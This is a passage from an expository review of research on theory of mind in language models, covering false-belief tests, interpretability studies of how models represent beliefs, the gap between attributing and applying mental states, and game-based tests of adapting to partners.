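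The perfect scores show that current models can read a story and apply these steps without error. They are weaker evidence that the models would come up with the steps on their own, because the method includes rules for who can observe what, such as that people in a room see what happens there and that everyone notices when someone enters or leaves. Shapira and colleagues had warned that detailed prompting can reveal the structure of a task to a model, much as the owner's hints guided the horse Clever Hans.

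### Fruit and films

Pang and colleagues wanted tests that differ from the familiar ones in their whole pattern, not just their details. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues describe a similar approach in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). They define a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. They argue that it should give coherent predictions, apply in different settings, and work the same way whether it is used to predict behaviour from mental states or to infer mental states from behaviour. They tested a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

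In their first setting, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two containers Jason would open. Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He likes at least one of the fruits, and his beliefs about what is in each container may be wrong. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. They tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

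GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules that took account of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. Rules that left one of these out matched less well. This is some evidence of coherence, but the test was easy because the right answer was the box 85% of the time.

The second setting has the same logical structure but replaces the containers with two films. One starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o applied one general model of how people choose, its answers about the fruit should have predicted its answers about the films. But its predictions of what the character would do had a correlation of only 0.48 between the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues also told it what the character had done and asked it to infer his mental states. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well between the settings,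 at 0.78, but its inferences about desires hardly did, at 0.18.

They also found that GPT-4o's inferences and predictions were often inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model is shown Jason walking to the basket and infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box holds only apples. Given those same mental states, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. In the Bayesian model this agreement is automatic, because the inference is calculated from the predictions. GPT-4o's answers showed little of this agreement, which suggests it was not using a single model for both.

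Some of the difference between the settings may be reasonable. Walking fifty steps is a small inconvenience, but many people would rather sit through a mediocre film than wait an extra 85 minutes for a better one. But that doesn't explain why predictions and inferences disagreed. The findings are also hard to reconcile with a 2023 study by Kanishk Gandhi and others, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) summarises. They tested inferences among what people perceive, believe and do, and reported that GPT-4 followed human patterns. A model can match people's answers to many stories and still lack a general theory that produces those answers.

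GPT-4o inferred beliefs more consistently across the two settings than anything else it inferred, so the results for belief attribution are better than the paper's title suggests.

### Which failures remain

False-belief stories were among the first tests on which models overtook people. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers a wide range of social abilities, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and people averaged 86.1%, but GPT-4 already scored higher than people on the false-belief questions.

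GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, made almost no mistakes on a more sensitive version of the false-belief test. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapted an experiment in which people estimate how likely a character is to look in each of several containers. People who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. GPT-5 showed no such bias, giving a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had left the object and 0% to the one where it really was. GPT-4o gave the original container only 43% when it didn't know where the object had gone and about 77% when it did, the reverse of the human bias.

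GPT-5's answers are right about what the character believes, but they express surprising certainty about what she will do. People sometimes forget where they put things or look in the wrong place, which the earlier calculation about Sally took into account.

Models therefore no longer fail on ordinary false-belief stories, or on nested beliefs when they have a procedure to follow. It is less clear whether they still make mistakes about transparent containers. The best-known results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and those on fruit and films come from GPT-4o. These results were good reasons to doubt those models, but OpenAI has since replaced all three several times.

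Language models may still have difficulty tracking beliefs in conversations. A test called FANToM uses discussions among several people, some of whom leave for a while and miss part of what the others say. The model sees the whole conversation and has to work out what someone who left believes. Lei and colleagues also tried RecToM on this test, and it did better than two earlier methods, but its advantage was clearest on Hi-ToM. They still describe inferring beliefs from partial information as an open challenge for language models. However, the studies they cite to show that strong models are unreliable date from 2022 and 2023, so those studies are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

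## How language models represent beliefs internally

When a language model answers that Sam expects chocolate, it may have represented her belief, or it may have used a shortcut that leads to the same answer. A better story can rule out one shortcut, but critics can usually think of another. Povinelli and Vonk faced this problem with chimpanzees, and it arose again with ToMnet. Researchers can record everything that happens inside an open language model as it processes a story, and can also change it.

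A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called its *activity*. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model represents Sally's belief, the representation must be somewhere in these numbers.

### Probes and interventions

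A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a model's activity. Suppose a researcher runs a model on several hundred stories. In half of them Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and in the rest she doesn't. The researcher records the activity at the last token, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the probe calculates:

probability that Sally thinks it is in the basket = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

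The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities match the stories. If the probe then classifies new stories correctly, the activity contains information about Sally's belief.

Finding information in a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. A passenger can judge a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but quieter tyres wouldn't slow the car down. To find out what causes an answer, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change some of the activity, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes. It should also change in the way they predicted, because damage almost anywhere in a model can produce wrong answers.

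### Steering a model's answers

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied both methods to Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed each story. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

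Probes on many attention heads could decode what was true. On most heads, probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were more than 80% accurate. What is true seems easier to decode in general than what a character believes. A survey in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Pythia-70m, about a hundredth the size of Mistral-7B, represents what an all-knowing reader would believe.

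Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding a chosen pattern to the activity of the most informative attention heads while it answered questions about characters' beliefs.

| Pattern added | True-belief version right | False-belief version right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
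| "This is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, but it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row illustrates why probes aren't enough. The researchers could decode the character's belief, but pushing the activity in the direction the probe found barely changed the answers.

The last pattern doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, and the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right almost twice as often as before. A model with only a bias towards naming whatever wasn't true would never get both right. The steering may have weakened the opposite bias, which had been hiding a distinction the model was already making. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, and the model got both versions right about as often as before.

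Steering Mistral with a pattern found using questions about beliefs also raised its accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do, from 30% to 40%. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats transfer between tasks as a sign that the represented beliefs affect behaviour. This inference is reasonable when steering transfers, as it did here. If only the probes had transferred, the result would show that the same information was present in both tasks, but not that the model used it.

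### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, reaches its answer. Steering doesn't reveal these steps. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

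The model relies on what the researchers call a *lookback*. It stores a label next to a piece of information, forms a matching label later in the text, and uses the match to find the information again. For Bob and the bottle, the process goes as follows:

1. The model labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
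2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels "first character" and "first object" together with "first drink". This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, their labels reach the last token. The model looks back for the place where it stored the same pair, and retrieves "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it looks back again, this time for the first drink, and retrieves the word "beer".

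If the question is about Bob and the cup, no stored pair matches, and the model answers "unknown".

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied activity from one story into another. Suppose the model is asked about Carla's cup in the original story, where the first drink is beer and the second, Carla's, is coffee. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When the researchers copied the activity at the last token from the tea story into the original at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity must have meant something like "first drink". A model that had only memorised how such stories end would not be expected to answer "beer". When they copied the activity after layer 56, by which time the model had retrieved the word itself, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases.

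Prakash and colleagues then added a sentence saying that Bob could observe Carla's actions, which makes "coffee" the right answer about Bob and the cup. The model gives this sentence its own label and carries a copy of the label forward to the question. Between layers 24 and 31, it matches the label with its copy and retrieves something about Carla, probably her label as the second character. It can then look up what Carla put in the cup, even though the question is about Bob.

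The evidence again comes from copying activity between stories, this time from one in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying the activity at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activity at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to copy both, as one would expect if two labels have to match. They could not establish exactly what the model retrieves, because in a story with two characters, anything that points to Carla would have the same effect.

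Qwen2.5-14B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B appear to use the same mechanism. But the main stories contain no false beliefs, since Bob is either right about a drink or has no belief about it. The instructions also stated that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. A system could therefore answer every question by recording who did what and who was watching. The researchers found signs of the same steps in the set of stories that Noor's comes from, which includes false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary.

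### Separating belief from reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how language models handle false beliefs. A typical prompt states that Anna believes the cup is blue and that in reality it is red. In the model's activity, the researchers found a *value slot* that holds a colour and a *router* that acts at the question, selecting whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one.

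The slot does not distinguish between belief and reality. The part of the activity that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, 87–95% as strongly. In every test, replacing the router's activity made the model switch from the real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, or the other way round. The replacement came from a sentence about a third colour, which never appeared in the answers, so the router must select between colours without containing one. When the researchers removed the router from a model called OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to 0%.

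In one model, a probe at the colour word distinguished the believed colour from the real one with perfect accuracy. But the slot that controls the answer at that word doesn't separate the two, so the probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the model separates them there.

In another set of prompts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Steele and colleagues varied the order of events so that a model couldn't succeed by naming the last colour. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief at least 98% of the time in three models. Beliefs the model had to infer from what Carol saw largely shared a slot with beliefs the text stated outright.

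This partly resembles decoupling, Leslie's idea that a child puts a copy of a thought in mental quotation marks. In both cases, the content of a belief is separate from the fact that someone believes it. But in Leslie's account, the child keeps the copy separate from reality as soon as it is made, whereas these models seem to separate belief from reality mainly when they answer a question.

### Beliefs, paintings and photographs

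Leslie also thought that pretence and belief share a format. In language models, the format seems to be shared even more widely. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found activity that controlled a colour in a hypothetical situation. The same activity also controlled colours in beliefs, paintings and the past. It scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models, on a scale where 0 means it worked no better than a random pattern and 1 means it worked as well as in the hypothetical sentences. Beliefs were no more separate from the other cases than those cases were from each other.

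A model may track beliefs with the same general mechanism it uses to keep a cup's colour in a painting apart from its real colour. Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), tested this with a version of Zaitchik's photograph task. In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of attention heads tracks whether an earlier representation still matches the world, and these heads affected the answer whether the outdated representation was a belief or a photograph. Some autistic children passed the photograph task but failed the false-belief task, which suggests that people rely on something more specific to beliefs. Damage to these attention heads should instead make the model worse at both tasks.

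However, the companion paper's evidence comes only from models with about three billion parameters, given beliefs that the text states outright. In the other paper, Steele and colleagues found that models of this size could not reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. That inference might still involve something specific to minds.

There is also some evidence of more specialised parts. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how models work, reports distinct attention heads for "personal" and "attributed" beliefs in the Pythia models. Disabling them confirmed these roles. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) reports that theory of mind in language models is integrated with the ability to work out what speakers mean. This would be surprising if models tracked beliefs only by storing colours and drinks.

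A model can still represent a belief using a general mechanism for tracking information, much as people use ordinary memory to keep track of where Sally left her marble. But a belief, unlike a photograph, combines with a person's desires to guide what they do, so a model that handled beliefs and photographs in exactly the same way would miss much of what makes beliefs useful for predicting behaviour.

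### Damaging a few parameters

If models track beliefs with general machinery, damage that impairs belief tracking should impair other abilities too. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that matter most for tasks like Kosinski's. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would increase the model's errors, selected the most sensitive ones, and excluded those that were also important for ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with an average value.

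In Llama-3-8B, changing at most 0.003% of the parameters lowered the average score on Kosinski's tasks from 62% to 49%. Random changes had no such effect. The size of the drop is somewhat misleading, because the researchers tried about 25 levels of damage for each model and reported the most harmful.

The same changes made most models worse at repeating a passage of text and at a general exam covering 57 subjects. In a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions, scores rose from 88% to 96% on false-belief stories about misleading labels, but fell from 41% to 17% when the character had looked inside the container. The model would show this pattern if it simply named the label more often.

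Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models encode the positions of words. Jamba, a model without this kind of encoding, did slightly better after the changes. The Stevens Institute of Technology quoted one of the researchers as saying that models use such patterns to form internal "beliefs". But a more general problem would explain the results at least as well. A model that can't find the right word in a story will get many questions wrong, including those about beliefs.

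### Longer stories and newer models

Most of these experiments use a few sentences about colours or drinks. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, none of their three models could consistently infer what each character believed from who could see whom. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends probing to video, including the household scenes in MMToM-QA, and finds that beliefs can also be decoded from models that process it. This makes it less likely that belief representations are peculiar to short texts, but decoding them doesn't show that the models use them.

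The largest model in these experiments, Llama-3.1-405B, dates from 2024, and the 2026 studies used much smaller ones. Outside researchers can't usually intervene in the best commercial models because companies don't release the parameters. GPT-5's nearly perfect answers about false beliefs may come from lookbacks and routers, or from something else.

A model may use a representation to answer one question but not another. Steele and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B about a coloured object and gave it a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Changing one part of the model's internal activity always changed the colour it named, but never changed who it said should get the object. Changing a different part always changed the recipient, but changed the named colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, and the colour was a fact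 about an object, not anyone's belief. But if beliefs work the same way, a model could correctly say what Sally believes and still reason as if she believed something else.

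## Do language models apply the beliefs they attribute?

Models much larger than Qwen2.5-3B show a similar gap between identifying a person's mental state and using it. Researchers ask a model what someone knows or believes, then ask questions it can answer correctly only by taking that into account. Models that nearly always get the first question right often answer the later ones as though the person had all the information the model has.

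### Choosing whom to help

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues created an early test of this kind from about 500 Sally–Anne stories in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023). In one story, Owen leaves a room with a suit in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves the suit to a basket. The original question is where Owen will look for the suit. In the new version, called *Thinking for Doing*, both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model has to choose which of them it would most want to help by giving him information. It should choose Owen, since Nathan already knows where the suit is.

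GPT-4 got 93% of the original questions right but only 50% of the new ones. Google's PaLM 2 fell from 87% to 30%, little better than the 26% expected from guessing. People found the new questions easy. At least 17 of 20 people agreed on the answer to each of about 80 sampled questions.

Scores rose sharply when Zhou and colleagues added the sentence "Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard". They also rose when the researchers said only that the information was about an object's location, without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models' main difficulty was finding the relevant inference among all those a story allows. They also tried a general prompt that told the model to predict what might happen next and then consider which action would help, which raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%.

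### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a larger test with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to realise that she can't see into a closed can. The model then answers three questions:

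- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? She isn't.
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? She will pay.
- **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was, because she had no way of knowing about the mould.

Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, misconduct that nobody saw, and the contents of locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers accepted, about a third. The checkers had to confirm, for example, that paying made sense only if Mary didn't know about the mould.

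Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the difference between naming and using a mental state as a formula:

explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy at naming the mental state − accuracy on questions that require using it

For SimpleToM, the second term covers the behaviour and judgment questions together. The table applies the formula to some of Gu and colleagues' results. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

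| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% | 63.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% | 52.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 27.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 46.3 |

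GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the study. It did better than GPT-4o but clearly worse than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap in the table only because it did badly on everything, so Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies along with the gap.

### Worse than guessing

GPT-4o's judgment score of 15% is far below chance, so it must have consistently blamed people for not acting on things they couldn't have known. It may have judged them by information that it had and they lacked, as young three-year-olds do in false-belief tasks.

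But a model could also give these answers because buying mouldy chips is a bad idea. It might call the purchase unreasonable even if it has correctly inferred that Mary doesn't know about the mould. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgment question on three models, and none scored above 30%. A single badly chosen phrase is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, although the other wordings may have been ambiguous in the same way. The behaviour question is better evidence, because Mary's next action doesn't depend on what "reasonable" means.

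SimpleToM also has no stories in which the person knows the hidden fact. The right answers are therefore always that she is unaware, that she will act accordingly, and that her action was reasonable. A model that always answered "no" to the awareness question, chose the cautious action and judged every action unreasonable would score 100%, 0% and 0% on the three questions. It would have the largest possible gap between the first score and the other two without inferring what anyone knows.

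No model in the table did this, but some of the high awareness scores may partly reflect a bias toward answering "no". Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models Gu and colleagues tested, scored 92% on awareness but only 22% on behaviour. Adding true-belief controls like Kosinski's might lower the awareness scores.

Attribution is also less reliable in longer texts. A 2026 rerun of the FANToM conversation test, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports that GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly for 67.4% of scenarios, compared with 87.5% for people.

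### When a prediction counts as attribution

Developmental psychologists treat the Sally–Anne task as a test of attribution, although children answer "Where will Sally look?" by predicting behaviour. Zhou and colleagues likewise count a prediction of where Owen will look as an inference about his mind, and only the choice of whom to help as a use of that inference. SimpleToM, by contrast, counts a prediction of what Mary will do as application. Saxena and colleagues adopt the SimpleToM classification, even though they describe the false-belief task as one in which a child predicts what someone will do.

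Predicting what a mistaken or uninformed person will do therefore counts as attribution in Zhou and colleagues' study and as application in SimpleToM. GPT-4 scored 93% in the first, and a later version scored 63% on the behaviour questions in the second.

GPT-4 could use a false belief to predict an action when the story was familiar. In a Sally–Anne story, someone leaves the room, which strongly hints that what she missed will matter, but Mary's story has no such hint. The behaviour scores may therefore be low more because the model fails to notice that Mary's ignorance matters than because it struggles to predict an action from a belief it has identified.

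When psychologists say that people attribute mental states without using them, they usually mean that people fail to use them when nobody is asking about them. The adults who reached for objects hidden from the director knew what she could see but didn't use that knowledge when they reached. Every SimpleToM question is about the character, so a model could close its gap on this test and still fail as those adults did.

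More realistic tests don't necessarily measure use either. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act out social situations in which one of them had a hidden motive. Another agent, playing the user, described the events to an assistant, which had to infer the motive. Biased descriptions swayed the twelve models in the study. The test measures attribution, because the assistant didn't have to do anything with the motive it inferred.

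### Reminding a model of its own answer

If a model doesn't think about what Mary knows, and so fails to predict that she will pay, a hint should help. Gu and colleagues tried several hints, including a reminder that put the awareness question and the model's own answer before the next question. The table gives accuracy on behaviour questions first, then on judgment questions.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
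|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Told to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder and the instruction about awareness | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

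Reasoning step by step often didn't help because the models reasoned about the wrong thing. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to a community garden. GPT-4o listed the facts, concluded that "the neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety", and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When prompted to think about what each person was aware of, it noticed that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

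These models could evidently predict and judge uninformed people's actions when given a cue to consider what those people knew. The high scores also suggest that the stories have clear answers. But the instruction about awareness tells a model what the test is about, and users rarely give such instructions when they ask for advice about a colleague or a friend.

### Missing capacity or unused competence

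Saxena and colleagues used similar methods to examine why the gap exists. On their *capacity-limitation* hypothesis, a model lacks some of the reasoning it needs to get from a mental state to a prediction, so closing the gap would require more capable models. On their *latent-competence* hypothesis, a model has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it, so closing the gap would require better ways to draw out what existing models can do.

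They tested three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Besides the reminder, they tried showing the model one behaviour question from the same family of scenarios together with its answer. They also tried training the model briefly on that answered question, by making three small adjustments to a set of added parameters. They undid these adjustments before the next test question. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

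| Help given | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| One answered example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Brief training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Without help, Llama almost always identified the person as unaware of the hidden fact, but it correctly predicted what she would do only 28.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 37.1% with the training alone, 63.2% with the reminder alone, and 69.7% with both, so most of the improvement came from the reminder.

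The reminder's success counts against the simplest version of the capacity hypothesis, in which Llama can't use a person's ignorance to predict their behaviour at all. But the reminder also picks out the one fact that matters, so Llama doesn't have to find it. A pupil may be able to subtract once a teacher has said that a problem calls for subtraction, yet be unable to recognise such problems on her own. If Llama is similarly unable to recognise when someone's knowledge matters, the reminder makes up for that missing ability, and its success doesn't show that Llama had the ability all along.

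The effect of the answered example is even harder to interpret. It raised Llama's behaviour score but nearly halved its judgment score, which would be odd if the model had learned to consider what people know. Llama may have learned only which kind of answer tends to be right on behaviour questions. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 3.1% to 42.2% on judgment after seeing an answered example from a different family of scenarios, but Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the model learned which answers are usually correct.

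Llama still got more than a third of the behaviour questions wrong after the reminder, but these errors don't show which hypothesis is right either, because a better hint might have helped it further. Accuracy under different prompts may never distinguish the two. Researchers could instead intervene on a model's internal activity, as in the experiments with Bob's bottle, to find out whether the model represents Mary's ignorance while predicting her behaviour but fails to use it.

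The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. When Gu and colleagues had the same version of Llama write its answers, it scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues instead took whichever answer the model gave a higher probability, and its judgment score was less than half as high. On another test, OpenToM, the three models' gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. However, its "explicit" questions were about characters' attitudes, and many of its "applied" questions were about what a character would conclude about an object, such as how full a basket was. The two sets therefore differ in much more than whether they require the model to use a mental state.

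### Predicting what someone will say next

A reminder repeats any mistake in the model's original answer, so *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave models the correct mental states directly. It used real conversations involving counselling, emotional support and persuasion. For the attribution questions, the model read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. For the forecasting questions, it read the correct descriptions but not the conversation, and chose which of four continuations fitted them.

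Across the three kinds of conversation, GPT-5 answered 93–95% of the attribution questions correctly but only 15–17% of the forecasting questions, where guessing would score 25%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 98–99% on attribution and 80–87% on forecasting. Both models were working from correct descriptions, so poor attribution can't explain GPT-5's low forecasting scores. Gemini's results show that at least some language models can do the task.

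It is less clear that GPT-5 was unable to use mental states. GPT-4o had written the wrong continuations, which closely resembled the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to 95%, 92% and 62%. They argue, probably correctly, that this easier version lets models choose by topic. However, GPT-5 scored below chance on the original version, so something about those wrong answers made GPT-5 more likely to choose them. Yadav and colleagues accept that they may contain traces of GPT-4o's style.

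There is also little evidence that people can do the task. A professional counsellor got all 20 questions in a sample right. A second expert, one of the researchers, got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had already discarded nearly half of the forecasting questions because their checkers didn't agree on the answers. Someone's beliefs and feelings rarely determine what they will say next, and in ordinary life people also know what has just been said.

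Yadav and colleagues then gave Gemini's written reasoning to a smaller model, Mistral 24B, and Mistral's score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%. With GPT-5's reasoning, it rose only to 7%. The researchers had removed references to the answer letters, but Gemini's text still included reasons for ruling out particular answers. Mistral may therefore have followed Gemini's conclusions without learning how to reason from the mental states.

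### Choosing an action in a character's place

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, choose actions for characters in 200 simulated scenes. In one scene, a character asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. Lombardi and Lenci varied which of the two characters knew about the handle and whether each knew what the other knew. The model then chose the listener's action from four options. Its accuracy was consistently low, and explicitly stating what each character knew about the other's knowledge didn't improve it.

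They concluded that earlier successes on theory-of-mind tests may have come from statistical patterns in training text. But most versions of the window scene don't require the listener to think about the speaker's beliefs. A listener who knows the handle is broken should say so, and one who doesn't know should try to open the window. The speaker's beliefs matter only when both characters know about the handle and each knows that the other knows. The question then can't be a request and must mean something like "Can it be opened anyway?" Since GPT-4o-mini did no better on the simpler versions, its main problem may have been keeping track of what its own character knew.

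## Language models in games and persuasion

Researchers have used games and persuasion to test whether language models can act on what they infer about others. Unlike the broken-window scene, where GPT-4o-mini chose one action in a written story and nobody responded, a game or an argument involves another party who responds, and someone who misreads that party does worse.

### Predicting a move and answering it

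Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, when they should measure *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to a particular partner. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's next move will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues think nobody should assume this about a language model.

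They measured literal theory of mind as the share of a partner's moves that a model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind, they measured how far the model fell short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (reward from the best possible play − reward the model earned) / number of rounds

In the simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best reply is always paper, which scores 1 per round. Choosing at random scores 0 on average, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 1 per round.

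In rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always made the same move, Meta's Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the partner's moves, but its regret was 0.97, so it played little better than at random. If it had chosen the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Random play works poorly against a partner who never changes their move, although it is the textbook strategy for the game because no opponent can exploit it.

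Llama-2 made its predictions and its moves in response to separate prompts, so it may not have been predicting anything when it chose a move. Riemer and colleagues therefore tried putting a model's prediction into the prompt for its next move, but a large gap remained. They even gave the newer Llama-3 70B its partner's next move, and its regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned the game from scratch. The model had nothing left to infer about its partner, so a failure to understand another mind can't explain this result. Llama-3 seems to have had trouble combining the rules, the payoffs and a long record of past rounds.

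A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse pattern. Its regret was only 0.07, lower than the simple program's, but when asked to predict its partner's moves, it was right only 64% of the time. Against a partner whose moves depended on the previous round, its regret rose to 0.91.

High regret is good evidence that a model isn't adapting to its partner. A program that only counts past moves can achieve low regret, though, so low regret is much weaker evidence that a model understands its partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves, without requiring it to represent anyone's mental states. Some later tests apply the term even more broadly. Yadav and colleagues describe their forecasting questions as a test of functional theory of mind, although a model that answers them is still only predicting what other people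 will say.

### An opponent who is watching

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. The researchers chose opponents that track the other player and so have expectations for that player to think about, unlike an opponent who always plays rock.

In the *inspection game*, the player is an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 cents for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. People earned points, which the researchers converted into money. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices over 150 rounds, so it inspected more if the employee shirked too often.

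Someone can play this game at several levels of *recursion*, the number of times one player's reasoning contains the other's:

- **Reinforcement learning** ignores the employer's mind and repeats whatever has paid well.
- **Fictitious play** estimates how likely the employer is to inspect from what the employer has done so far, and chooses the best reply.
- **Influence play** also allows for the employer's reaction to the employee's own choices.

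In the model that Sohail and colleagues used, influence play updates the employee's belief that the employer won't inspect as follows:

new belief = old belief + η × (employer's choice − old belief) + κ × (employee's choice − what the employer expected)

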